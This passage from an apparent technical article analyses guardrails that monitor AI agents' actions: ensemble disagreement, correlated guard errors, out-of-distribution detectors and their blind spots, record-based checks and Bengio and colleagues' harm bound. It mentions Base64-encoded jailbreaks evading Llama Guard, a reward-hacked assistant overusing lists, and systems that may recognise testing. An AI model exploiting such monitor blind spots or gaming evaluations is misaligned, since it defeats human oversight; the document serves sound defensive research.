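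As models grew, the invisible part of the epistemic loss, which disagreement does not reveal, fell faster than the visible part in all six fitted series of models. For pairs of Qwen models, the exponents were 0.118 for the visible part and 0.276 for the invisible part, so making the models ten times larger cut the first by 24% and the second by 47%. If 20% of the epistemic loss was visible before the increase, about 26% would be visible after it. Larger models thus disagree less with each other, but their disagreement accounts for a larger share of their epistemic loss.

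Some other results are also encouraging for guardrails. Disagreement could be several times higher on specialised material such as chess games, chemical notation and formal proofs. In the larger public models, it was also better at picking out the passages where the models had most to learn than either a single model's entropy or a probe trained on a model's internal activity. The researchers could not directly observe how much the models had to learn, so they estimated it from the gap between each model's predictions and those of a fixed reference model, usually a larger one.

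However, the study measured next-token prediction, not judgments of harm. Whether a deletion destroys something valuable depends on facts outside the text, and nobody has shown that disagreement among guard models follows the same exponents. The visible share also depends on the estimated floor. The researchers considered floors from 0.26 to 0.33 nats per byte of text, and for some of them the share rises only slightly with size. Two ways of extending the curves fit the data about equally well, so the share at much larger sizes is uncertain. The decline in disagreement does not depend on the floor.

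### The cost of cheap ensembles

Few developers can afford to train five large language models from scratch to get one guardrail. A cheaper method is to train one model part of the way, make copies, and continue training each copy on the remaining data in a different order. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this on their small models and found that the copies differ much less than independent models do. If the copies share a fraction *f* of their training, the proportion of disagreement lost is approximately

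0.857 × f^0.445

Copies that share the first half of their training lose about 63% of the disagreement. The early part of training matters most, since sharing just the first tenth removes about 31%. If the formula holds beyond the tested range, copies that share 90% of their training would lose about 82%.

Many developers use a method called LoRA, which uses even fewer computing resources. It freezes the original model and trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. An ensemble can then consist of one large model and several adapters. In the researchers' tests, pairs of adapters disagreed a quarter to half as much as pairs of full copies made at the same point, five-eighths of the way through training. By the formula, the full copies kept about 30% of the disagreement between independent models, so the adapters kept roughly 8% to 15%. Even much larger adapters had less than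 half the disagreement of full copies.

Mühlematter and colleagues (2026) reported good diversity from LoRA ensembles in classification tasks, which are closer to what a guardrail does. But as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out, the study compared adapters with fully fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model, so it does not show how much diversity independent pretraining would have added.

Eisenstein and colleagues compared reward models that came from different pretraining runs with ones that differed only in fine-tuning. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each version five times. The 25 reward models at each size had almost the same accuracy on familiar data. However, when choosing the best of 16 new responses, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different responses more than half the time on two of the tasks.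 In a summarisation task, summaries selected by an ensemble from different pretraining runs beat unselected ones 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for an average single model.

Five guard models fine-tuned from the same open model form the weaker kind of ensemble. Rewarding members for disagreeing during training does not solve this. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried it, disagreement rose, but the individual members got worse by nearly as much as the ensemble gained.

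Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, tried replacing the large members with draft models, the small models that some systems already run to speed up a larger model by guessing its next tokens. They trained six drafts to imitate a model with 8 billion parameters. They then estimated uncertainty by adding how much the drafts' predictions differed from each other to how far their average was from the large model's own prediction. With drafts of 1 billion parameters each, this took 58% of the computation of a method that runs the large model three times with slightly altered weights. It was almost as good at detecting wrong answers, ranking a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one 77.8% of the time, compared with 78.2% for the other method.

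When the drafts differed only in their random starting points, they all converged on the large model's average prediction and their disagreement nearly vanished. Training each draft on a separate part of the data prevented this.

The researchers tested only school-level mathematics problems, and in a comparison using larger drafts, untrained drafts detected wrong answers just as well as the specially trained ones. The trained drafts also learned to reproduce disagreement among copies of a single model, which differed only by random noise added to the weights. If that model is confidently wrong and stays that way when a little noise is added, drafts that imitate it well will be wrong too.

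### Epistemic collapse

Some researchers argue that disagreement shrinks so much in large models that it stops being a useful signal. Kirsch calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse. He first demonstrated it with ensembles of smaller ensembles. As the smaller ensembles grow, their average predictions converge, so the disagreement between them goes to zero, even on inputs where the individual networks differ widely.

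In one experiment, 24 image classifiers were trained on pictures of animals and vehicles and sorted into groups. When the groups were larger, they disagreed less on photographs of house numbers, which were unlike anything in the training data. Their disagreement also became somewhat less useful for separating these photographs from familiar pictures.

Kirsch suggests that a single large network may work like an ensemble, because it averages over many internal parts that would give different answers alone. To support this, he extracted ten smaller networks from one wide network trained on handwritten digits. They disagreed with each other nearly as much as the members of a normally trained ensemble do. He acknowledges that this does not prove the explanation.

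Disagreement among models can shrink as the models grow and still help identify unfamiliar inputs. When Kirsch trained ensembles of increasingly wide networks on the digits, their disagreement fell on both familiar and unfamiliar images but distinguished the two slightly better. This is compatible with Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' finding that disagreement fell with size while its share of the error grew. A guardrail that refers actions to a person whenever disagreement exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.03 nats, may therefore stop doing so after its developer moves to larger guard models, even if they are no more reliable on novel actions.

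Vieira and colleagues found a more serious failure in graph neural networks, which make predictions about connected things such as roads or the atoms in a molecule. On standard image benchmarks, a deep ensemble typically gives the correct answer about 20% more probability than a single network does. In their graph classification tasks, ensembles of five networks improved on a single network by less than 1%. The improvement was no larger with ten networks or on data that differed from the training data. On a map of road traffic, the ensemble's uncertainty was low almost everywhere, even far from the roads it was trained on. Its probabilities were worse than those of a baseline that gave every road the same prediction, although its point estimates of traffic speed were better.

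They attribute this to the way these networks repeatedly mix each point's information with that of its neighbours, which smooths away differences between members. Language models work differently, so the result is little evidence of how much guard models would disagree. It does show that training five networks from different starting points does not guarantee a useful measure of uncertainty, so developers have to check this for the kind of model they use.

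### What agreement among guards shows

A guard model's verdict deserves little trust if it changes with the random seed used in fine-tuning. If five guard models built on one base model agree, their verdict probably does not depend on accidents of fine-tuning, such as the order of the training examples. But they could all still be wrong because of a flaw in the base model, errors in the shared training labels or missing information in the input.

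Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensemble members can make the same mistakes even when each had its own pretraining run. They trained an assistant to produce responses that an ensemble of reward models scored highly. After training, about half of its answers included lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. The ensemble did not prevent this because all its members overrated answers with lists. To explain the failure, the researchers argue that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Low disagreement therefore does not show that an action is familiar.

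Studies of language models as judges give a sense of how much evidence agreement provides. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would carry the same amount of information:

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) applied this formula to ten judges that chose the better of two responses. The judges came from five base models, each with two styles of prompt. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so together they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Two judges trained from the same Qwen model with different random seeds had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39. At that level, five guards would be equivalent to about two independent ones, and adding more copies would never bring the total to three. The formula describes how much independent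 information the judges provide and does not predict how often their majority is right.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The judges agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of these. Equally accurate judges whose errors were independent would have been right on 99.99%. An error rate of one in eleven would be alarming in a guardrail that treats a unanimous "safe" as permission to delete a database.

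Judges built on different base models sometimes share fewer errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product descriptions and found an error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Hossain and colleagues found no such advantage on their main dataset, where the best models from different companies also shared many mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The correlation between the errors of strong models and those of weaker open models was only 0.07. Adding five weaker judges to six strong ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but a majority vote of the three strongest was more accurate than a vote of all eleven.

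These judges rated text, and much less evidence exists on groups of guards that check agents' actions. *MAS-Guard* (2026) uses three guards for agents, but each checks for a different danger: hostile instructions from the user, hostile instructions in a tool's results, or a sensitive action that the user did not intend. If only one raises an alarm, the guards have not disagreed, so the difference between their results can't be used to estimate uncertainty.

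Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, gave an agent's proposed payments to twelve small guard models from four families and found that those reading the same evidence tended to approve the same bad payments. Requiring approval from guards that had read at least two different records was as safe as the best rule that only counted votes, and it wrongly blocked 0.9% of correct payments instead of 7.4%. No rule for combining the twelve models withstood every test, but adding a simple program that compares the payment's fields with the records made such a rule possible.

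The experiment covered payments, where independent records exist, and it counted verdicts without measuring the spread of harm probabilities. Its lesson about evidence still applies to the call to `ledger-sync`. Five guards that see only the name `reconcile` may all give the call a 2% probability of harm for the same bad reason. Adding one guard that has read the interface's documentation would help more than adding five more that see only the name.

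## Detecting that an action is unlike the training data

Five guard models can agree about the call to `ledger-sync` because none of them was trained on similar calls. A guardrail can instead check directly whether a proposed action resembles the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors attempt this by computing a score for each input and raising an alarm when the score passes a threshold. An alarm is a reason to distrust the guardrail's estimate of 2%, however confident the guard model is.

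### Three families of detector

An output-based detector uses the probabilities that a classifier gives to its labels. The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability of the label the classifier favours:

s(x) = max P(c | x), taken over the labels c

The detector flags the input *x* when s(x) is low. The score measures only how clearly one known label outscores the others. For a guard model with two labels, s(x) is the model's confidence in its verdict. A harm probability of 2% gives a score of 98%, so the detector would accept the call to `ledger-sync` as familiar.

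A feature-based detector looks inside the network, usually at the layer just before the output, where the network represents each input as a list of numbers called features. The developer calculates the average features μ_c of the training examples with each label, and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. The Mahalanobis distance then measures how far the features f(x) of a new input lie from the nearest average:

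d(x) = min √[(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)], taken over the labels c

The matrix converts distances into units of normal variation. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1, and a new input is 5 away from the average on both. That is half a standard deviation on the first feature and five on the second, so the distance is √(0.5² + 5²), or about 5. A large distance means the input has an unusual effect on this particular network.

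A density-based detector uses a generative model, which assigns a probability to the whole input instead of to a label. For text, the log-likelihood adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens, each given the ones before it:

log p(x) = Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

The detector flags inputs with a low likelihood. Likelihood measures how often the source of the training data would produce exactly this input, but not whether some other source would be more likely to produce it.

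*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that all three families of methods measure something other than what their users want to know, and that small improvements to the scores cannot fix this. Most of its evidence comes from images, so applying it to agents' actions requires some inference.

### How often unfamiliar inputs get through

The researchers tested four output-based detectors on 14 image classifiers. The familiar images came from ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and the unfamiliar images came from three collections with other content, such as textures. They set each threshold so that the detector accepted 95% of the familiar images. On average, each detector also accepted over 60% of the unfamiliar images, and the one based on maximum softmax probability accepted 66.5%. Even with the largest classifier,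 the detectors accepted 45% to 56% of the images in the hardest collection.

The results on language were worse. The researchers tested the detectors on a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model was right 96.3% of the time on familiar material. When the sentences came from image captions instead, the detectors accepted 95% to 96% of them as familiar, which is no better than accepting 95% at random. For sentences from a question-answering dataset, the acceptance rate was above 92% according to the paper's text, but 83% to 88% in its detailed results.

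These figures depend on the choice of threshold, so researchers also report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs that a detector flags against the share of familiar inputs it wrongly flags, at every threshold. The area equals the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen OOD input as more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

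Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. They then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect photographs of dogs, with an AUROC of 0.537.

### Why a classifier can miss what is new

Training didn't require the network to distinguish dogs from cats, because it could tell cats from airplanes and trucks by features such as fur and ears, which dogs also have. When the researchers plotted the features, the dogs overlapped almost entirely with the cats, and no distance formula can separate inputs whose features are the same.

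A guard model could plausibly fail in the same way. Suppose it has learned to separate harmless reports from harmful deletions mainly by the wording of the command. The word `reconcile` resembles the wording of a report, so the call may land in the middle of the harmless cluster. The call is harmful if it overwrites the accounts, but the model may have no feature for this if its training examples never required one.

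To measure how much error comes from missing features, Li and colleagues trained a simple "oracle" classifier on the features of images labeled as familiar or out-of-distribution (OOD). Even with these labels, which a real detector would not have, the classifier could not fully separate familiar from OOD images in the difficult collections.

In other cases the network did have useful features, but irrelevant ones obscured them. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped with one OOD collection made detection worse on others, so a developer cannot choose them without knowing what the unfamiliar inputs will look like. In a guardrail, the features that help detect an unknown program might be useless for detecting a familiar program aimed at an unfamiliar server.

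Output-based detectors also wrongly flag familiar inputs that are hard to label. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a classifier is rightly unsure which label to choose. The detectors separated these photographs from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, a small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. A guardrail with the same faults would flag a common kind of deletion because reviewers often disagree about it, but accept `ledger-sync` with 98% confidence.

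Density-based detectors avoid the problem of missing labels but have another one. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is OOD are proportional to a ratio:

p(x | OOD) / p(x | familiar)

A model of the familiar data estimates only how likely an input is among familiar data, not how likely it is among OOD data. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD numbers from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar numbers scores −2 and 2 as equally unusual, although 2 is far more likely to be OOD. Its AUROC works out to 0.86. A badly wrong model that places the familiar numbers far below 0 would score larger numbers as more unusual, and its AUROC would be 0.92.

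The same thing happened with real data. A density model of image features got steadily better at detecting one collection of out-of-distribution images as the researchers deliberately made it fit the familiar images less well. A modern image generator failed badly at detecting textures but did reasonably well on nature photographs.

Commands could cause similar trouble because they often contain random identifiers. Even a perfect model can't predict random digits, so a string of 32 random hexadecimal digits lowers a command's log-likelihood by about 89. A routine command to delete a temporary file with such a name could look much stranger than `ledger-sync reconcile`, which consists of ordinary words.

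### Attempts to repair the detectors

Combining an output-based score with a feature-based one helped some of the classifiers recognise textures, but did not consistently help on the other collections. If the network represents a new input exactly like a familiar one, neither score detects it.

Outlier exposure changes the training instead. The developer collects a set of outliers, which are examples from outside the familiar data, and trains the classifier to be as unsure as possible about them. With *K* labels, the training loss is

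loss = average of −ln P(y | x) over familiar examples + α × average of −(1/K) Σ ln P(c | x′) over outliers

Here *y* is the correct label of a familiar example *x*, *x′* is an outlier, and α sets the weight of the outliers. For a guard model with two labels, the penalty on an outlier is lowest when the model gives each label a probability of 50%.

In Li and colleagues' test, this training improved detection for most collections of new objects but not for handwritten digits, which looked very different from the outliers. It also reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar objects, such as blurred photographs. A guard model might likewise become less accurate when a harmless command arrives in a new format. Demirkiran and Ernstberger's rewritten tool calls already caused many false blocks, and training a model to be unsure about odd-looking commands could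 cause more.

Another remedy is to add a label for anything unseen. The researchers trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the "unseen" class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in that class, since they resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the familiar categories. Similarly, a guard model trained with unknown cloud-storage tools as its "unseen" examples might recognise another storage tool as new but still treat `ledger-sync` as another reporting tool.

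*TrajAD* (2026) applies a related idea to agents. It altered good runs to add errors such as invented arguments and endless loops, then trained a model on both the good and the altered runs. The model detected such errors better than general-purpose models did. But the developers knew how to produce these kinds of error, so the result is only weak evidence that the model would detect kinds that nobody thought of.

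Larger models trained on more varied data learn more of the features that reveal unfamiliar inputs, but the improvement was slow in Li and colleagues' tests. Even with the largest model, the oracle's AUROC on the hardest collection was more than 5 points below perfect. Some models did much better because their earlier training had included pictures of the supposedly unseen objects. By analogy, a larger guard model may have been trained on the documentation of many public tools, but it won't have been trained on documentation for a company's private interface.

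The last remedy uses epistemic uncertainty, for instance the disagreement within an ensemble. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as a model trains on more familiar data, even though unfamiliar inputs remain just as common. They trained a final layer on features from a larger network to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks, and tracked the range of parameters consistent with the data. As they added training images, this range narrowed and detection of unfamiliar images got worse, until it was close to that of a single network with no measure of epistemic uncertainty. Similarly, ten million more examples of ordinary shell commands could reduce a guard model's uncertainty about its parameters without teaching it anything about `ledger-sync`.

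This objection is strongest for simple models, because familiar data can determine their few parameters. In a more complex model, two hypotheses might agree on every familiar action but disagree about `reconcile`, and no number of familiar examples would show which was right. The uncertainty would remain, but a detector could use it only if it kept both hypotheses. Ensembles often fail to do this. For example, Eisenstein and colleagues found that all their reward models made the same mistake.

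### Tests on agents' runs

Few studies have tried these detectors on agents. One of the most direct tests comes from Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters served simulated airline and retail customers, and the researchers recorded *d* numbers from its internal activity just before each step. From 64 successful runs they calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each number *h*. The score of a new step was

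z = √[(1/d) Σ ((h_i − μ_i) / σ_i)²]

This is a simplified Mahalanobis distance that ignores how the numbers vary together. Each run received the score of its strangest step.

The scores separated failed runs from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.787. Counting the steps gave 0.716, and a similar distance based on the text of the conversation gave 0.551. A language model acting as a judge did no better than chance. So the agent's internal activity carried information that the text did not. The scores' AUROC fell to 0.624 on failures in which no tool had returned an error.

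Naagarajan and Streif tried to detect failure rather than novelty, and in most of the failed runs the agent gave up early without doing anything harmful. A guardrail would instead need to detect unfamiliar actions that could cause harm.

The AUROC also does not reflect how rare failures are. Suppose the threshold flags 10% of successful runs. If 5% of all runs fail, a quarter of the alarms are correct, but if 1% fail, only 6% are, or about six of the 105 alarms in 1,000 runs. The records of successful runs also had to match the agent and the kind of task, so a developer who switched to a new model would have to collect new ones.

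In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) tested classifiers trained to recognise attacks in completed sessions of tool calls. The classifiers don't detect novelty, but the results show how much easier a test is when its tasks are familiar. A network that used only metadata, such as tool names and response lengths, had an AUROC of 0.898 when the training and test sessions shared tasks, and 0.640 when the test tasks were new. For a version that also read the content of the calls and responses, the AUROC fell from 0.992 to 0.891.

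Other classifiers that read the content reached about 0.975 on new tasks, so a large drop is not inevitable. But training and testing used the same kinds of attacks, and some were still hard to detect. When an attacker changed only the input to a tool, for example by substituting another file path, one of the better networks caught 21 of 57 attacks. Zavrak suggests that such a substitution may change the numerical representation of the text too little to stand out from normal variation.

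Two other studies also suggest that outlier detectors can miss abnormal behavior that closely resembles normal behavior. *AegisUI* (2026) tested an outlier detector on interfaces generated by agents, and the detector missed manipulative ones that changed only a button label or two. In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025), the plotted features of some abnormal runs of a stock-market system overlapped with those of normal runs.

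### When the kind of novelty is known

Detectors can work well when a developer knows roughly what kind of unfamiliar input to expect. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a small guard model to detect new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety rules. Such attacks can defeat an ordinary guard model. Llama Guard caught 72% of a set of harmful requests in plain English, but only 12% after the researchers encoded them in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits.

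AdaptiveGuard is a guardrail trained on ordinary prompts, with 17,176 jailbreaks used as outliers. It flags a prompt when its Mahalanobis distance is above a threshold that only 1% of the familiar training prompts exceeded. In a test with 1,050 prompts from ten types of jailbreak and 954 ordinary prompts, it caught 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. It did better than an output-based score, a likelihood ratio and a measure of disagreement.

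This is a strong result on a useful task, but the task is easier than recognising any new action. The outliers used in training were also jailbreaks, so the model had examples of the kind of difference it had to detect. The familiar training prompts were all under 100 characters, and many jailbreaks wrap the request in a long template, so length alone may have helped the model tell them apart.

Yang and colleagues also used the detected jailbreaks to update the guard model. It typically needed only two examples to reach its best performance on a new type of attack, and its performance on ordinary prompts hardly changed. But the updates excluded the detector's false alarms. A deployed guardrail that treated every unfamiliar input as harmful could learn to block harmless ones just as quickly.

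### Checking an action against a record

A guardrail can detect some kinds of novelty without a learned detector. It can keep a list of the tools it has been tested on, the types of argument they accept and the destinations they may contact, and check each proposed action against that list. On the first call to `ledger-sync`, the lookup finds no entry, regardless of how the guard model interprets the word "reconcile". How to handle an unrecognised tool is a separate policy decision.

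Here is what such a lookup would find for four actions.

| Proposed action | Tool | Argument type | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a scratch file with a bizarre name | On record | On record | On record |
| Call `ledger-sync` for the first time | New | New | New |
| Email a customer list to an unknown address | On record | On record | New |
| Delete a colleague's job on a shared server | On record | On record | On record |

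The lookup handles the bizarre file name better than a density-based detector might, because it ignores details that the developer considered irrelevant. But it misses the colleague's job, because the record doesn't include who owns the job. Adding an entry for ownership would help, but someone has to realize beforehand that ownership matters. A tool can also change while keeping the same name, so the record should include each tool's version or a fingerprint of its code.

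Even simple checks could catch a useful share of errors. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested a critic, a model that looks for certain faults in an agent's tool calls, on unfamiliar tools. Only 27% of the failed runs contained those kinds of faults. Many of the others involved tools the agent had invented or arguments of the wrong type, such as text where the tool required a whole number. An ordinary program can find both by comparing the call with the list of available tools and their declared formats.

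A record can also cover the order of actions. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) broke recorded runs into short sequences of tool calls and checked whether each sequence in a new run had occurred before. If it had, a language model compared the details with conditions drawn from the records. For example, in a simulated clinic, sending a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat department would pass the sequence check but fail the check on details.

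The clinic test included 150 malicious runs with sequences absent from the records. TraceAegis caught 140 to 143 of them, depending on the language model it used. The same models alone caught 96 to 135. But this kind of check would also flag new sequences that are harmless, and the main results don't include a separate false-alarm rate for them. That rate is very important for agents that keep receiving new tools.

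Other monitors use recorded runs to predict danger, and can have trouble with situations that those runs don't cover. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, which together define a state. For a household agent, the facts might be whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. From 30 recorded runs per task, ProbGuard estimates how likely each state is to follow another, then calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe. In simulated household tasks, warning the agent whenever this probability fell below 90% cut unsafe outcomes from 41% to 14%, while completed tasks fell from 59% to 48%.

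ProbGuard makes some allowance for thin records. It adds one to the count of every transition that its developers consider possible:

P(j | i) = (n_ij + 1) / (n_i + k_i)

Here n_ij is the number of times state *j* followed state *i*, n_i is the number of recorded transitions out of *i*, and k_i is the number of states that could follow *i*. If the records contain 27 transitions out of a state with three possible successors, a successor that never occurred gets a probability of 1/30, or about 3%.

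This covers new transitions between known states, but not new states. ProbGuard's algorithm builds its list of states from the recorded runs, doesn't update it while the agent works, and gives no rule for a state missing from the list. With no records of such a state, the formula would give each of three possible successors a probability of one third, which looks like an estimate but reflects only the number of options. It would be more accurate for the monitor to report that it has no record of the state.

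A new danger may not produce a new state. If the household agent puts a towel on a lit burner, the state is still "stove on, agent in kitchen." ProbGuard would look up that state and return the probability it learned from runs without a towel.

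## Bounding harm over all plausible theories

ProbGuard treats a towel on a lit burner as an ordinary kitchen situation because it has only one model of the household. A guardrail could instead keep many theories of how the world works and calculate the risk of an action under each. Bengio and colleagues presented a guardrail of this kind at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025. It estimates an action's risk using the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible given the evidence. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the true probability of harm is unlikely to exceed this estimate.

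In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio wants such a bound for every action because tests before deployment are spot checks. An AI system may pass them and still cause harm in real use, either because conditions differ from those in the tests or because it recognised that it was being tested.

### A committee of theories

Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people. Every member has a theory that fits the available evidence, and one theory is correct, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of harm, the majority can pull the average far below the correct member's estimate. The highest estimate can't be below the correct member's, but adopting it lets a single alarmist block everything, so the committee should listen only to members whose theories are plausible enough.

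A theory τ, in this sense, gives a probability for every possible series of observations and a probability of harm for every action in every situation. The guardrail starts with a prior P(τ), the weight it gives each theory before seeing any data. Bayes' rule then turns the prior into a posterior, the weight of each theory after the data *D*:

P(τ | D) = P(τ) × P(D | τ) / Σ P(τ′) × P(D | τ′), summed over all theories τ′

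The two readings of `ledger-sync reconcile`, with weights of 96% and 4%, are small theories of this sort. Their weighted average harm probability is 2%, but if a 4% weight counts as plausible, the pessimistic estimate is 50%.

### Three theories about one command

Suppose `ledger-sync` also accepts the instruction `prune`, and the guardrail has three theories about what `prune` removes.

| What `prune` removes | Posterior | Harm probability | Product |
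|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary copies | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| Old entries that some reports still use | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.024 |
| Every entry found in only one set of accounts | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.019 |

The products add up to 0.052, which is the average harm probability. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.10 would allow the action on this basis.

Bengio and colleagues propose two more cautious rules. The first multiplies each theory's posterior by its harm probability, finds the theory with the largest result, and uses that theory's harm probability. Here that is the second theory, so the rule gives 0.30.

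The second rule ranks the theories from most to least probable and selects a set of plausible ones using a cut-off α between zero and one. A theory is in the set if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The rule then takes the highest harm probability in the set. For the three theories, the ratios of posterior to combined posterior, which are compared with α, are 1, 0.08/0.98 = 0.082, and 0.02/1.00 = 0.02.

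| Rule | Estimate | Verdict at a threshold of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the posterior | 0.052 | Allow |
| Largest product | 0.30 | Block |
| Plausible set, α = 0.05 | 0.30 | Block |
| Plausible set, α = 0.01 | 0.95 | Block |
| Plausible set, α = 0.10 | 0.01 | Allow |

The last row shows that the second rule is cautious only when α is small. When α is 0.10, the rule includes only the most popular theory, and the estimate is lower than the plain average.

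Taking the maximum over an ensemble of guard models is a rough version of the same idea, but a small ensemble would usually miss a theory with a weight of 2%. A guardrail with the full posterior always has access to that theory and its weight.

### The bound for independent data

The first rule comes with a guarantee, Proposition 3.3 of the paper, for data that are independent and identically distributed, meaning that each observation comes from the same source and doesn't depend on earlier ones. The proposition also assumes a set of theories that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, each predicting a different pattern of observations. The true theory must be in the set and have a prior probability above zero.

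Under these conditions, the posterior probability of the true theory tends to one as data accumulate, so after some number of observations *N* it stays the most probable theory. From then on, the first rule never underestimates the true probability of harm.

The proof takes one line of algebra. Write w* and h* for the true theory's posterior and harm probability, and w and h for those of the theory the rule picks. The rule picks the largest product, so w × h ≥ w* × h*. Once the true theory is the most probable, w* ≥ w. Therefore

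w* × h ≥ w × h ≥ w* × h*

and dividing by w* gives h ≥ h*.

The weak point is *N*, because a guardrail cannot check whether it has reached that number. The proposition guarantees that *N* exists but does not establish how large it is. If the third theory about `prune` is true, the rule currently gives 0.30 when the real figure is 0.95.

More data may not help either. The logarithm of the ratio between the true theory's posterior and a rival's grows, on average, by a fixed amount per observation. This amount is the relative entropy, which measures how differently the two theories predict the data. If the data contain no calls to `prune`, the three theories predict them equally well and the amount is zero. The guarantee requires all theories to predict different patterns, so it then doesn't apply to novel actions, where it matters most.

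Nor are an agent's data independent. What an agent sees depends on what it did before, and its tools change over time.

### The bound for any data

Proposition 4.5 drops both requirements. The data can depend on the past in any way, and different theories may make the same predictions. The developer chooses δ, the chance of failure to accept, and must then set the cut-off so that

α < δ × P(τ*)

where P(τ*) is the prior of the true theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following then holds at every time *t* and for every proposed action *x*:

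P(harm | x, τ*, data up to t) ≤ max P(harm | x, τ, data up to t), taken over the plausible set at time t

The single failure chance δ covers the whole run, however many actions the agent proposes. A guardrail with a separate 5% chance of failure on each check would almost certainly fail at least once in a thousand checks. With a single δ, however, one failure may lead the guardrail to underestimate the risk of many actions in a row.

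The condition on α is strict even in the small example. Suppose each theory about `prune` started with a prior of one third. A 95% guarantee then requires α below 0.05/3, or about 0.017. All three theories pass that cut-off, so the guaranteed bound is 0.95. Using α = 0.05 gives a lower estimate of 0.30, but with a guarantee of only about 85%.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that doesn't require building the plausible set. It equals the largest product of a theory's posterior and the harm probability under that theory, divided by δ × P(τ*). For `prune` this gives 0.024/0.017, or about 1.4, which is useless as a bound because no probability exceeds 1.

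### Why the truth stays in the plausible set

The proof of Proposition 4.5 tracks W = 1 / P(τ* | data), the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior probability. W is large when the evidence makes the true theory look implausible.

When a new observation *z* arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies *W* by m(z) / p*(z). Here p*(z) is the probability that the true theory gave to *z*, and m(z) is the average probability that all the theories gave to it, weighted by their current posteriors. Since the observation really does come from the true theory, the expected new value is

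Σ p*(z) × W × m(z) / p*(z) = W × Σ m(z) ≤ W

with the sums running over every *z* that the true theory considers possible. The p*(z) terms cancel, and the m(z) add up to at most one. So *W* never rises on average, which makes it what mathematicians call a supermartingale.

Suppose two theories have equal posteriors, so *W* = 2. The true theory gives an event a probability of 80% and the other gives it 40%, for an average of 60%. If the event happens, *W* falls to 2 × 0.6/0.8 = 1.5, and the true theory's posterior rises to 67%. If it doesn't happen, *W* rises to 2 × 0.4/0.2 = 4, and the true theory's posterior drops to 25%. The expected value of *W* is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 2, the same as before, because misleading evidence can raise *W* a lot but is correspondingly rare.

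Under Ville's inequality, from 1939, the chance that a non-negative supermartingale starting at W₀ ever reaches a level λ is at most W₀/λ. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share price. If holding the share never makes money on average, the chance that its price ever rises twentyfold is at most one in twenty, because otherwise an investor could profit on average by holding the share until it rose that far and then selling.

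Since W₀ = 1/P(τ*), setting λ = 1/(δ × P(τ*)) makes the chance that W ever reaches λ at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. If the prior is 10% and δ is 5%, this lower bound is 0.5%.

Because α is below this floor, the true theory's posterior is always above α. The combined posterior of any group of theories is at most one, so the true theory always passes the test for the plausible set. The highest harm probability in the set is therefore at least as high as the true theory's.

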